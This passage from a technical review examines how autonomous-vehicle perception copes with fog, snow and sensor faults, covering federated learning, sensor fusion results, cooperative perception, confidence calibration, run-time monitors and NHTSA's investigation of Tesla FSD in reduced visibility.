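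*Personalized and Adaptive Federated Learning for Canine Cardiomegaly Keypoint Prediction* (2026), which uses X-rays of dogs' hearts, multiplies a client's weight by 1 + 0.3·q, where q is a quality score based on the client's error on validation data. *OCT-FedSIR* (2026), which uses eye scans, predicts which clients have noisy labels and multiplies each one's weight by exp(−d), where d runs from 0 to about 1 and measures how far that client's parameters are from those of the nearest client predicted to be clean.

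The next table applies these rules to the fleet of 100 vehicles, assuming that quality scores run from 0 to 1 and that the snow vehicles get the worst possible score under each rule.

| Rule | Snow vehicles' share of the average |
|---|---|
| Every vehicle counts equally | 5.0% |
| By number of frames (FedAvg) | 2.1% |
| Bonus of up to 30% for quality | 1.6% |
| Half weight for poor quality | 1.0% |
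| Distance penalty, as in *OCT-FedSIR* | 0.8% |

The two medical rules at least keep every client. *FedAgain* (2026), on kidney stones, goes further and gives minimal influence to clients with high errors or unusual models. It treats a client as more trustworthy if its data represent the whole population. This rule would reduce the influence of a hospital with a bad camera, but also that of the only vehicles that have recorded snow.

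Measuring the error on different data doesn't solve the problem. A snow vehicle's error may be high on its own recordings because the scenes are hard, and it may also be high on a shared test set of mostly clear images because the vehicle has learned about snow instead. *FedE2E* (2026) trains complete driving systems with a single exchange between clients and server. It weights clients by how consistent their internal features are with one another, which could also favour the majority's weather.

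*Active Client Selection in Federated Trajectory Prediction with Uncertainty-Awareness and Heterogeneous Complexity* (2026) takes the opposite approach, giving priority to clients with uncertain and complex data when training models that predict how road users will move. It mentions snowy regions as one source of different driving behaviour. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which choosing clients with higher losses made training converge faster. For perception, such a policy would help the snow vehicles, but it might also give priority to a car with a dirty lens because its detector is uncertain.

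### Can a server recognise corrupted data?

In *Different Corruptions, Different Signals*, Scott, Luo and Ho (2026) tested two possible warning signs. One is uncertainty, which depends only on the image. The other is the loss, which is high when the model's answer disagrees with the label. They divided each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers), among ten clients. Two to eight clients had corrupted data, with either random noise or wrong labels on 20% to 60% of their images.

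The group measured how often a corrupted image was scored as more suspicious than a clean one from the same client. Guessing would give 50%. For wrong labels, the loss ranked the two images correctly 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, while uncertainty did no better than guessing. For noisy images, the best uncertainty measure was correct 67% and 66% of the time, respectively, and the loss was correct 64% of the time on both datasets.

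Uncertainty did not reveal the wrong labels, which were the harmful corruption. When 60% of the images at eight of the ten clients had wrong labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.7% to 31.1%. With the same amount of image noise, accuracy was 70.8%. A server that rejected clients with uncertain images would have removed harmless data and kept the wrong labels.

Comparing whole clients was less reliable than comparing images within one client. Scott and colleagues ranked the clients while all of them still had clean data. The ones they later corrupted ranked as more suspicious between 36% and 67% of the time, depending on the measure and dataset, so ordinary differences between clients can look like corruption.

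Fog is harder to classify because it can degrade an image and its labels together. If an annotator misses a faint car that the model detects, the high loss reveals the error, but if the model misses the car too, the loss is low and the frame looks fine. Scott and colleagues assigned wrong labels at random and warn that consistent errors could have different effects. They also tested accuracy only on clean images, so their experiment can't show whether noisy training data would help a model in noisy conditions. That possible benefit is the main reason to keep snow recordings.

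Snow affects every vehicle on the same road, but a sensor fault usually affects only one. If four cars lose 30% of their distant LiDAR points in a snowfall and a fifth loses 80%, the fifth probably has ice on its sensor. If it still loses far more points than the others on the next clear day, it probably has a lasting fault. AutoFed, Sense4FL and FedCKA make neither comparison. A server could make both without receiving the recordings, but it would need to know roughly where and when each car drove, which gives up some privacy.

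Roadside sensors could provide another check. In *Road Supervised Federated Learning with Bug-Aware Sensor Placement*, Chen, Wang and colleagues use them to correct the boxes that vehicles produce for their own training. The system adds missed objects, deletes boxes that the roadside sensors don't confirm, and replaces inaccurate ones. It adds an object only if the vehicle's own scan contains enough points on it, so the model isn't trained to report objects the vehicle can't detect.

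A vehicle that needs many more corrections than others on the same street probably has a faulty sensor. However, Chen and colleagues tested the system with only four simulated vehicles and no bad weather. Fog would affect the roadside LiDARs too, and if one of them failed to detect a real car, the system could delete a correct box from the vehicle's training data.

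## Can other sensors or other vehicles make up for a degraded one?

A car with mud on its LiDAR still has its cameras and radar, and it may also receive data from the car ahead. The extra data help only if the perception model gives the bad sensor less influence. Otherwise, a detector with two sensors can do worse than one that uses only the better sensor.

### Where to combine the data

Early fusion merges the raw measurements, for example by giving each LiDAR point the colour of the matching camera pixel. In feature-level fusion, a separate network for each sensor extracts features, often laid out on a map of the ground, and another network turns the combined features into bounding boxes. Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and merges the resulting boxes.

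Late fusion keeps working if one sensor fails, but it discards weak evidence. If a camera detector and a LiDAR detector each give a distant cyclist a confidence of 0.25 and the cut-off is 0.3, neither reports the cyclist. Early and feature-level fusion can combine the two weak signals, but they also let one sensor's errors distort the result.

A fusion model trained in clear weather tends to rely on LiDAR for position because LiDAR is so accurate in clear air. Suppose the camera's distance estimates are typically off by 2 metres and the LiDAR's by 0.1 metres. The average with the smallest expected error weights each sensor by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, so the LiDAR gets 99.75% of the weight. If fog then makes the LiDAR report a point at 5 metres instead of the car at 40 metres, the old weights give a combined distance of 5.1 metres, even if the camera is right. A neural network doesn't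 calculate this average, but training in clear weather encourages the same reliance on LiDAR and provides few examples of badly wrong LiDAR readings.

### The problem in "Seeing Through Fog"

In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) showed how much this can harm detection. They drove 10,000 kilometres in northern Europe with a camera, LiDAR, radar and a gated camera, which times its exposure to a laser flash to reject most backscatter. They trained detectors only on clear-weather frames and tested them on real fog, snow and rain recorded in other places. The table shows average precision for cars at the middle of three difficulty levels. The fusion networks used all four sensors.

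| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| LiDAR only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Early fusion | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| Features joined just before the boxes | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Features exchanged at several stages | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| The same, with entropy weighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

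In dense fog, the two simpler fusion networks scored 9 and 10 points below the camera-only detector, although they received the same camera images.

The entropy weighting in the last row uses the same entropy formula as the Place3D score for LiDAR layouts, but here p is the share of pixels with each value in a 16-by-16-pixel patch. A patch of uniform grey fog therefore has an entropy of 0, and a patch with varied detail has a higher one. The group projected the LiDAR and radar data into the camera image so that the same formula works for every sensor. The network turns the entropy into multipliers between 0 and 1 that scale each sensor's features. This requires no foggy training data.

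But entropy measures variety, which camera noise or scattered false points can also increase. The weighting also helped more in clear weather (5.3 points) than in dense fog (4.2), so recognising fog can't be its only benefit. Some of the robustness may come from the training, when the group randomly switched off sensors half the time. The test probably also overstates the camera's value, because these detectors draw their boxes in the camera image, where distance matters little.

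### Newer detectors in simulated weather

*SARFusion* includes a more recent comparison on nuScenes with simulated weather. The scores are mAP.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 |
| CMT | Both | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 |
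| SARFusion | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 |

BEVFusion lost 14.4 points in fog, almost as many as the LiDAR-only detector did, which suggests that it relied heavily on LiDAR. It still beat both single-sensor detectors, so fusion helped even without special protection.

SARFusion lost only 1.9 points in fog. For each possible object, it chooses between a camera branch, a LiDAR branch and a branch that uses both. During training, the network learned to choose the other sensor's branch when one sensor was degraded or removed. CMT, the second-best detector in fog, also trained with sensors missing, so it is unclear how much of SARFusion's advantage comes from choosing a branch and how much from training with degraded or missing sensors. The tests that isolate its components used clean data, on which the complete system beat a single fusion branch by only 0.4 points.

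### Taking a sensor away in real weather

The K-Radar results in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) are more informative about losing a sensor. The paper's network divides the ground into small patches and learns how much attention to give each sensor in each patch. Paek and Kong trained it on all seven combinations of camera, LiDAR and 4D radar, then tested the same weights with different sensors available. The scores are average precision (AP) for cars with a required overlap of 0.3.

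| Sensors | All weather | Normal | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, LiDAR and radar | 79.3 | 78.8 | 74.2 | 65.8 |
| No camera | 77.3 | 77.7 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| No radar | 76.4 | 78.3 | 64.2 | 57.1 |
| No LiDAR | 52.7 | 49.1 | 46.0 | 57.2 |
| All three, camera damaged | 77.6 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| All three, LiDAR damaged | 58.9 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 58.2 |

Adding radar raised the score by only half a point in normal weather, but by 10 points in sleet and almost 9 in heavy snow. K-Radar's LiDAR had frost and snow on its front in those last two conditions, so radar made up for part of what the degraded LiDAR lost. But radar could not fully replace LiDAR. Without LiDAR, the score in normal weather fell by almost 30 points.

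The damaged LiDAR was better than none, so the network apparently wasn't misled by it. But this damage removes measurements, whereas fog and snow also add false ones. The camera results are less useful because the camera-only score was just 14.8, which left little room for a drop. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a camera-LiDAR detector trained with random sensor dropouts. The detector kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without LiDAR.

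A detector can be less accurate with a blocked camera than with no camera. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added camera images to two existing LiDAR-radar detectors and grouped K-Radar's drives by how much of the image the weather had blocked. On drives where the camera was completely blocked, adding its images through ordinary fusion lowered one detector's AP from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4.

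Their remedy estimates how reliable each part of the image is and reduces the influence of the bad parts, which brought the two scores back to 59.0 and 38.4. When the first detector had to learn reliability from its detection errors alone, its overall AP fell from 78.6 to 76.4. When Park and colleagues also trained it with labels marking each image as clear or blocked, AP rose to 80.2, and allowing for small calibration errors raised it to 82.0. A network may therefore need labelled examples of failed sensors to learn when to ignore one, and ordinary driving datasets rarely have such labels.

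### Switching from LiDAR to radar in smoke

A vehicle also uses its sensors to work out its own position. LiDAR odometry does this by comparing successive scans, so it can fail when smoke, dust or fog hides the surroundings.

In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested radar as a backup for LiDAR on a ground robot in two tunnels. The robot made one run in clear air and one in dense artificial smoke in each tunnel. It calculated one position from LiDAR and a motion sensor and another from radar and the same motion sensor, and software selected which to use.

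To judge the LiDAR, the software reduces each scan to twelve numbers. Six describe how many points the scan contains and how densely they fill the space. The others are the scan's age, the gap between the LiDAR and radar positions, the shift in the centre of the point cloud, the robot's rotation speed, and the median and spread of the intensities. An autoencoder learned to reproduce sequences of 100 scans from a clear run in the first tunnel. Its error is

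e = ‖F − F′‖²/(12·W)

where F contains the twelve numbers for each of W = 100 scans and F′ is the network's reproduction. The error rises when the LiDAR data no longer look like the clear run. The software averages it over the last 50 scans and switches to radar if the average exceeds a limit that 99% of the clear sequences stayed below. It also switches if no scan has arrived for 1.5 seconds.

The robot switches completely from LiDAR to the other sensor instead of gradually shifting weight between them. In the first tunnel, it switched after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the LiDAR stopped delivering scans. Without the six numbers on point count and density, it switched only 5 seconds before the scans stopped. In both clear runs, it used LiDAR throughout.

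The LiDAR position was badly wrong in the smoke, with a root-mean-square difference of about 18 kilometres from the position the robot used. The radar position differed from the one used by only 1.11 metres. Nobody measured the robot's true position, so these figures measure agreement between estimates rather than accuracy.

Much of that agreement was automatic, because the robot adopted the radar position for 72% of the run. The whole difference must come from the other 28%, when the two positions were about 2.1 metres apart by the same measure. They had differed by 6.5 centimetres in clear air, so the LiDAR had probably drifted well before the switch.

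A car would need to react faster. At this LiDAR's five scans a second, the average covers 10 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 280 metres. A severe fault would cross the limit before the 10 seconds are up, but a mild one might not.

### Help from other vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share what they sense. They can send raw measurements, features or bounding boxes. This lets a car detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or one that its own dirty camera missed.

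In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) built a system in which two cars and roadside sensors share bounding boxes in a standard message format. The receiving car converts the boxes to its own coordinates, corrects for movement since the measurement, and merges them with its own. Boxes take little bandwidth, and vehicles with different sensors can exchange them. The system improved awareness of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users by up to 18% over the car's own sensors. It depends on an accurate position for each sender, since a two-metre error in that position shifts every object the sender shares by two metres.

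In June 2026, Yazgan and colleagues published simulations testing whether 4D radar makes cooperation more robust. Up to five connected vehicles shared features over at most 70 metres. The researchers replaced LiDAR with radar in an existing system that also uses cameras, and added radar to another that uses only LiDAR. Both modified systems give extra weight to places where the radar measures movement. All the models were trained in clear weather. The table shows AP in dense traffic with a required overlap of 0.5.

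| Weather | LiDAR and camera | Radar and camera | LiDAR only | LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 62.0 | 54.5 | 69.2 | 70.9 |
| Light rain | 59.1 | 53.2 | 63.3 | 68.0 |
| Heavy rain | 61.1 | 54.4 | 61.5 | 68.9 |
| Fog | 34.3 | 53.4 | 35.8 | 56.8 |
| Fog and rain | 29.1 | 52.0 | 31.3 | 54.0 |

Replacing LiDAR with radar lowered the score by 7.5 points in clear weather and raised it by 19 points in fog. The system with both did best in every condition, but it still lost 14 points in fog.

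The group did not degrade the radar data, which partly explains why the radar scores are so stable. This omission matters little in fog, but in heavy rain the 7-point advantage from adding radar is probably too high. The simulation also leaves out ghost targets, which would affect the scores in any weather.

In real fog recordings from a single truck, simply adding radar to a LiDAR detector lowered its AP for cars from 25.8 to 24.5. With all the radar processing from the simulations, including older radar points corrected for movement, AP reached 33.8. This supports the radar processing but doesn't test cooperation between vehicles, since only one truck was used.

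### Vehicles in the same fog

Fog usually surrounds every vehicle on a stretch of road, so their errors are correlated. Suppose two cars each miss 10% of pedestrians in thin fog and 50% in thick fog, and both kinds of fog are equally common. Each car misses 30% overall. If their errors were fully independent, both would miss the same pedestrian 9% of the time. But the cars share the same fog, so even if their errors are independent within each kind, both miss 1% in thin fog and 25% in thick fog, or 13% on average. The figure would be higher still if both cars ran the same model, with the same mistakes learned from the same labels.

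In Yazgan and colleagues' simulations, the cooperating vehicles were all in the same weather, and fog nearly halved their LiDAR-only score. Without a single-vehicle score for comparison, it is unclear how much worse one car would have done alone.

A second vehicle in the same fog can still help if it is closer to the object. When visibility is 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of their contrast in a camera image, while one 10 metres away keeps 74%. A roadside camera at a crossing could therefore be valuable in fog.

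### How one vehicle's errors reach another

Cooperation with other vehicles can stop helping a car when those vehicles are in fog, even if the car itself is not. *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this by adding fog to the images of every vehicle except the receiving car. When the partners' images were clear, cooperation raised that car's AP from 38.3 to 56.8. When the partners were in severe fog, its AP was 37.3, slightly worse than with no partners.

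Correcting a partner's features worked better than deleting the parts that look most unusual, which did worse than deleting random parts in all 24 tests. Networks of this kind subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a typical spread, and both values normally come from the training data. Wang and colleagues recalculated them from each partner's current images. Across four fusion models, this raised AP in severe fog from between 29 and 37 to between 43 and 59. The method leaves the receiving car's own processing unchanged, so it doesn't solve the problem of fog that surrounds every car.

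LiDAR errors can also spread through shared data, and errors in the points around an object can cause a model to miss it. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Repairing Cooperative Perception under Adverse Weather*, took 22,642 correct detections from clear simulated scans and added weather either to the points on vehicles or to the points around them. In fog, changes on the vehicles caused more misses than changes in the surroundings (9,703 against 5,774). In snow, changes in the surroundings caused more than twice as many misses as changes on the vehicles (10,092 against 4,739). When the group restored the clear-weather features around the objects, 98.6% of the misses caused by snow in the surroundings disappeared, so snow beside a car can evidently corrupt the features that describe the car.

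Results on real recordings were mixed. One repair method adjusts doubtful boxes and ranks them again using LiDAR points from both the receiver and its partner. It raised AP by 3.7 points in a heavy snowfall recorded by roadside LiDARs. In one rainy recording, it raised AP by 5 points, but the cooperative detector still did worse than the receiver alone.

False objects can spread in the same way. If vehicles share raw points, a cloud of spray enters the receiver's scan. If they share only boxes, the spray does harm only if the sender's detector mistakes it for a car, and the receiver then has no points to check the box against. If the receiver also saves that box as a pseudo-label, the false car could end up in its training data even though its own sensors were clean.

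## How can anyone tell that perception is no longer reliable?

A car can discount data from a muddy sensor, or from a partner in fog, only if it can tell that the data are bad. It can't calculate average precision on the road because that requires labels. It has only its sensor data and the model's boxes with their confidence scores to go on.

Reliability is separate from accuracy. Suppose two detectors each miss three of ten pedestrians on a foggy stretch of road, so their recall is the same. The first is safer because it gives the stretch a low confidence and the car slows down, while the second reports the stretch as clear with high confidence and the car keeps its speed.

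### Does a confidence of 0.9 mean 90%?

Confidence calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If 90% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the boxes into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b/N)·|acc_b − conf_b|

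where n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, N is the total number of boxes, acc_b is the share of the bin's boxes that are right and conf_b is their average confidence. Here is an invented example with two bins:

| Bin | Boxes | Average confidence | Right in clear weather | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.90 | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.30 | 12 (30%) | 8 (20%) |

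In clear weather the ECE is 0. In fog it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16, so the detector is on average 16 percentage points too confident. If it lowered its confidence in fog to 0.70 and 0.20, the ECE would be 0 again. The detector would not find any more cars, but the vehicle's planning software could use the confidence scores to judge how reliable the boxes are.

An average over the whole fleet can hide poor calibration in fog. If the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.16 in fog, but only 1% of the bounding boxes come from fog and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the overall ECE is just 0.0016.

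Average precision doesn't reveal it either, because AP uses the confidence scores only to rank the boxes. Halving every score in the example would leave AP unchanged but raise the ECE in clear weather from 0 to 0.33. A detector that loses 30 points of AP in fog may or may not show any sign of the loss in its confidence scores.

### Why a missed object has no score

The expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the boxes a detector reports. If a road has 100 cars and the detector reports ten boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and nine of them are right, its ECE is 0 although it missed 91 cars.

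Some missed objects still appear in the detector's output as low-scoring boxes. If a barely visible pedestrian gets a confidence score of 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.3, software can still find the discarded box and treat that spot with caution. But a network that has learned to treat small clusters of LiDAR points as background may give a car in fog a score of 0.01, the same as empty road, so software can't use the score to tell them apart. A missed object is easier to notice if the detector found it a second ago than if it never found it.

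Perception software can require evidence that the road is clear before treating it as empty. If LiDAR pulses reach the asphalt 40 metres ahead and return, nothing large is blocking them. If no pulse returns, the software can mark that patch as unknown. This works less well in rain, because a wet road reflects most of the light away from the car. Much of the road would then be marked unknown, and a car that stopped for every unknown patch would make little progress.

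### Noisy data or unfamiliar data?

A model can be uncertain because its sensor data are poor (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has never learned about that kind of scene (epistemic uncertainty). If snowflakes hide most of a pedestrian, more training cannot recover the missing data. If a model is uncertain about a car with half a metre of snow on its roof, training on more such cars should help.

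To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, developers train the network to predict the likely error of each box along with the box itself, which takes only one run of the network. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, which involves running the network many times with different random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs differ.

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2018), an early test on LiDAR data, found that epistemic uncertainty was high for samples unlike the training data, such as very large vehicles and ghost objects. Aleatoric uncertainty rose with distance and with how much of a vehicle was hidden, but it depended little on whether the detection was accurate. Including aleatoric uncertainty in training still improved detection by 1% to 5%.

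According to the paper, epistemic uncertainty takes too long to estimate on the road. If one run takes 50 milliseconds, 20 runs take a second, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 28 metres in that time. Faster chips may have changed this since 2018.

Epistemic uncertainty is also useful after the drive. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a project that used it to choose which LiDAR samples people should label. In another project, setting a threshold on this uncertainty reduced errors on unfamiliar objects more than setting one on the ordinary confidence score.

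*Beyond the Snowflakes* reports that snow added both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the paired clear and snowy recordings of CADC+, and that it acts as a data domain of its own. If snow does add both kinds of uncertainty, more winter recordings would remove only part of the total. The car would have to deal with the rest by driving more slowly, cleaning its sensors or relying on a different sensor.

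### Checks that run while the car drives

A run-time monitor is software that checks the sensors and the model during the drive. The main kinds fail in different ways. The first two in the table rely on measurements that are also used to grade recordings.

| Check | Method | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lens | Look for blocked pixels | A thin film that only dims the view, or drops that run across the lens |
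| Visibility | Measure the loss of contrast | Patchy fog, glare, or a scene with nothing distant in it |
| Sensor disagreement | Compare the objects or positions that each sensor gives | Weather that degrades several sensors at once |
| Unfamiliar input | Measure how far the data differ from the training data | A normal-looking scan from which one object is missing |

Carmakers already use the first kind. Tesla updated a feature that drives a parked car to its owner so that it detects blocked cameras and handles snow and condensation better, according to EVWire's *NHTSA closes Tesla Actually Smart Summon ASS investigation*. The first update came in January 2025, less than two weeks after the US safety agency NHTSA announced an investigation of the feature, and the last came that November. The agency then closed the investigation. Responding to a blocked camera is easier for a parked car,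 which can stay where it is, than for a car on a motorway, which has to keep driving until it reaches a safe place to stop.

Disagreement between sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion can also hide a degraded sensor without identifying it. They describe a system by Jin and colleagues that treats the radar as a fault-free reference for diagnosing the camera and LiDAR. This assumption is reasonable in fog, but less so in heavy rain or with water on the radar's cover. A majority vote among the three sensors can fail in fog, which degrades the camera and LiDAR together, because if both miss a car, they could outvote the radar that detects it.

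Monitors also need their own training data. Possenti and colleagues say that most diagnostic models learn from datasets dominated by bad weather, with few hardware or software faults. Their fault-injection software labels every altered frame with the fault type, affected part and severity, so developers can check whether a monitor identifies the right cause.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. The smoke detector on the tunnel robot used a threshold that 1% of clear sequences exceeded. At the same rate, a car that checked consecutive ten-second sequences would average 3.6 false alarms per hour of clear driving, which few drivers would tolerate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then detects real fog later or misses it.

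### Do multimodal models recognise what they cannot observe?

Some developers want to use vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, to interpret road scenes. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can judge how much the sensors reveal. It has more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions based on about 1,300 test frames from K-Radar. It presents the LiDAR and radar data as maps seen from above so that the models can read them as images.

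To answer the observability questions, a model must determine whether an object is fully, partly or not at all observable in the camera, LiDAR or radar data, which sensor shows it best, and whether the sensors agree. Other questions test spatial understanding and decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Observability | Spatial understanding | Choosing a cautious action | Finding the risk | Judging a planned path |
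|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 92.2 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 99.8 | 68.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 99.8 | 60.1 | 79.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (made for driving) | 14.3 | 32.6 | 99.6 | 56.8 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| ObsDrive (Qwen2.5VL-7B after training) | 65.3 | 83.9 | 99.4 | 61.3 | 99.0 |

The models did worst on observability, especially on choosing the sensor that shows an object best, where GPT-5 scored 19.4% and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 27.7%. Random guessing would have scored 33% if the questions offered only the three sensors.

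Twelve of the 15 untrained models chose the cautious action more than 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models recognise uncertainty, though Yan and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. Alpamayo-1.5 was right about observability only 14% of the time and still chose the cautious action in nearly every case. A model that always answered "slow down" would probably do about as well, but it would be useless as a monitor on a real road because it would also brake in clear weather.

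The effect of weather is unclear too. In Yan and colleagues' results on observability by sensor, seven of the 11 untrained models scored highest in some kind of bad weather, although they write that most models do best in normal weather. GPT-5, for example, scored 39.6 in normal weather and 53.6 in sleet. Two of the other four models have identical figures in all five kinds of weather, which looks like a copying error. K-Radar's bad-weather drives also took place on different roads, so the questions may have been easier there.

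Two vision-language models wrote the first observability labels. Gemini-3.1-Pro then refined them, and this may have helped Gemini in the test. People with doctoral-level training then checked the questions against the sensor data.

ObsDrive shows that training can help. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5VL-7B on questions from normal weather and then, by reinforcement learning, on questions from bad weather. Its observability score rose by more than 20 points. Its score on planned paths rose from 52.2 to 99.0, but this gain is suspicious because nearly all of it came from the normal-weather training. The model may have learned how the group constructs its unsafe paths. On a separate benchmark with simulated fog, rain, snow and darkness, the trained model beat the original by only 0.1 to 2.4 points.

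### Faults, limits and permitted weather

Two international standards divide safety hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448, also called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. In Possenti and colleagues' taxonomy, hardware, calibration and software problems are faults under ISO 26262. Fog, rain and dirt fall under ISO 21448 because they expose the limits of a system that is working as designed.

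A LiDAR that stops detecting a car at 60 metres could fall under either standard. If an ageing laser has lost half its power, the sensor is faulty and a workshop can replace it. If the sensor is new and the air is foggy, there is nothing to repair, and the developer has to improve the design or keep the car from driving in such fog. Both causes can act together. An old laser may be adequate in clear air but fail in thin fog that a new one could handle, so testing each cause separately would miss this failure.

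Developers can keep the car out of such fog by limiting its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which they designed it to drive. "Light fog" is a poor limit because it has no exact boundary. A limit in metres is better, and it can depend on speed. If a car starts braking half a second after it detects an obstacle and then slows by six metres per second every second, it needs v/2 + v²/12 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. In the example fog with 100 metres of visibility, a LiDAR that could detect a dark target at 50 metres in clear air detects it at 24 metres, so the car should drive no faster than about 50 kilometres per hour. For the brighter target in that example, detectable at 48 metres, the limit would be about 76 kilometres per hour.

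Both limits would be lower on a slippery road. A limit helps only if the car can detect that it has reached that limit, which depends on the monitors above. A city-wide weather report is too coarse to show a fog bank in one valley.

### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the company has to decide in advance when they may operate. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) described Waymo's preparations for winter. By then, the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. Its cars use cameras, radar and LiDAR, with heating and automatic cleaning for the sensors.

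According to Waymo, its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low grip. Each car also collects weather data and shares it with the rest of the fleet in the city, so the first car to reach the fog bank could warn the others. Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, and then sets guidelines for when the cars may operate in local conditions.

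The account gives no visibility limit, snowfall rate or detection score, so outsiders can't check how cautious the guidelines are. The tens of thousands of miles driven in snow are also less than a thousandth of the more than 100 million fully autonomous miles Waymo has reported. Miles chosen for difficult snow are more useful than ordinary ones, but they may include few of the rare events that matter most.

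### Waymo and Tesla this winter

In November 2026, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* reported that Tesla and Waymo were bringing robotaxis to Metro Detroit after operating largely in warmer places. Their presence there does not show that either company will carry passengers through a snowstorm.

Tesla, which uses only cameras, has also begun to run cars that no passenger could take over, because they have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a small number of these Cybercabs began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September, and Tesla plans to expand gradually to more places. The agency opened an audit the same day into how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards. The audit does not concern how the car copes with weather.

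Tesla limits its robotaxi service at night. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said this is because pets are hard to see in the dark (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

### The US investigation of Tesla

The most detailed public evidence about a monitor that may have failed comes from NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. The investigation is about software for detecting when the cameras' view has degraded, which Tesla introduced when it began to give up radar in mid-2021.

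NHTSA's investigation of Tesla FSD collisions in reduced visibility began in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (*NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

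NHTSA counts nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA describes these problems as concerns and has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

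A last-moment alert is of little use. A driver who takes two seconds to react at 100 kilometres per hour, and then brakes as hard as the car in the fog example, travels about 120 metres before stopping. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, no camera would show a stopped car that far ahead. The software therefore has to warn the driver about the fog before any obstacle is visible.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. In March the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency suspects that the updated software also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn in time, and it is examining six more incidents.

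Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million cars would require knowing how far the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. Interpreting that rate would require a comparison with ordinary drivers in the same conditions. The count may also be too low. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

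The agency's questions show what outsiders would need to judge such a monitor. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, it asks for

- the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or dust
- the detector's threshold, and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases
- the time from the first appearance of poor visibility to its detection, and from there to the alert
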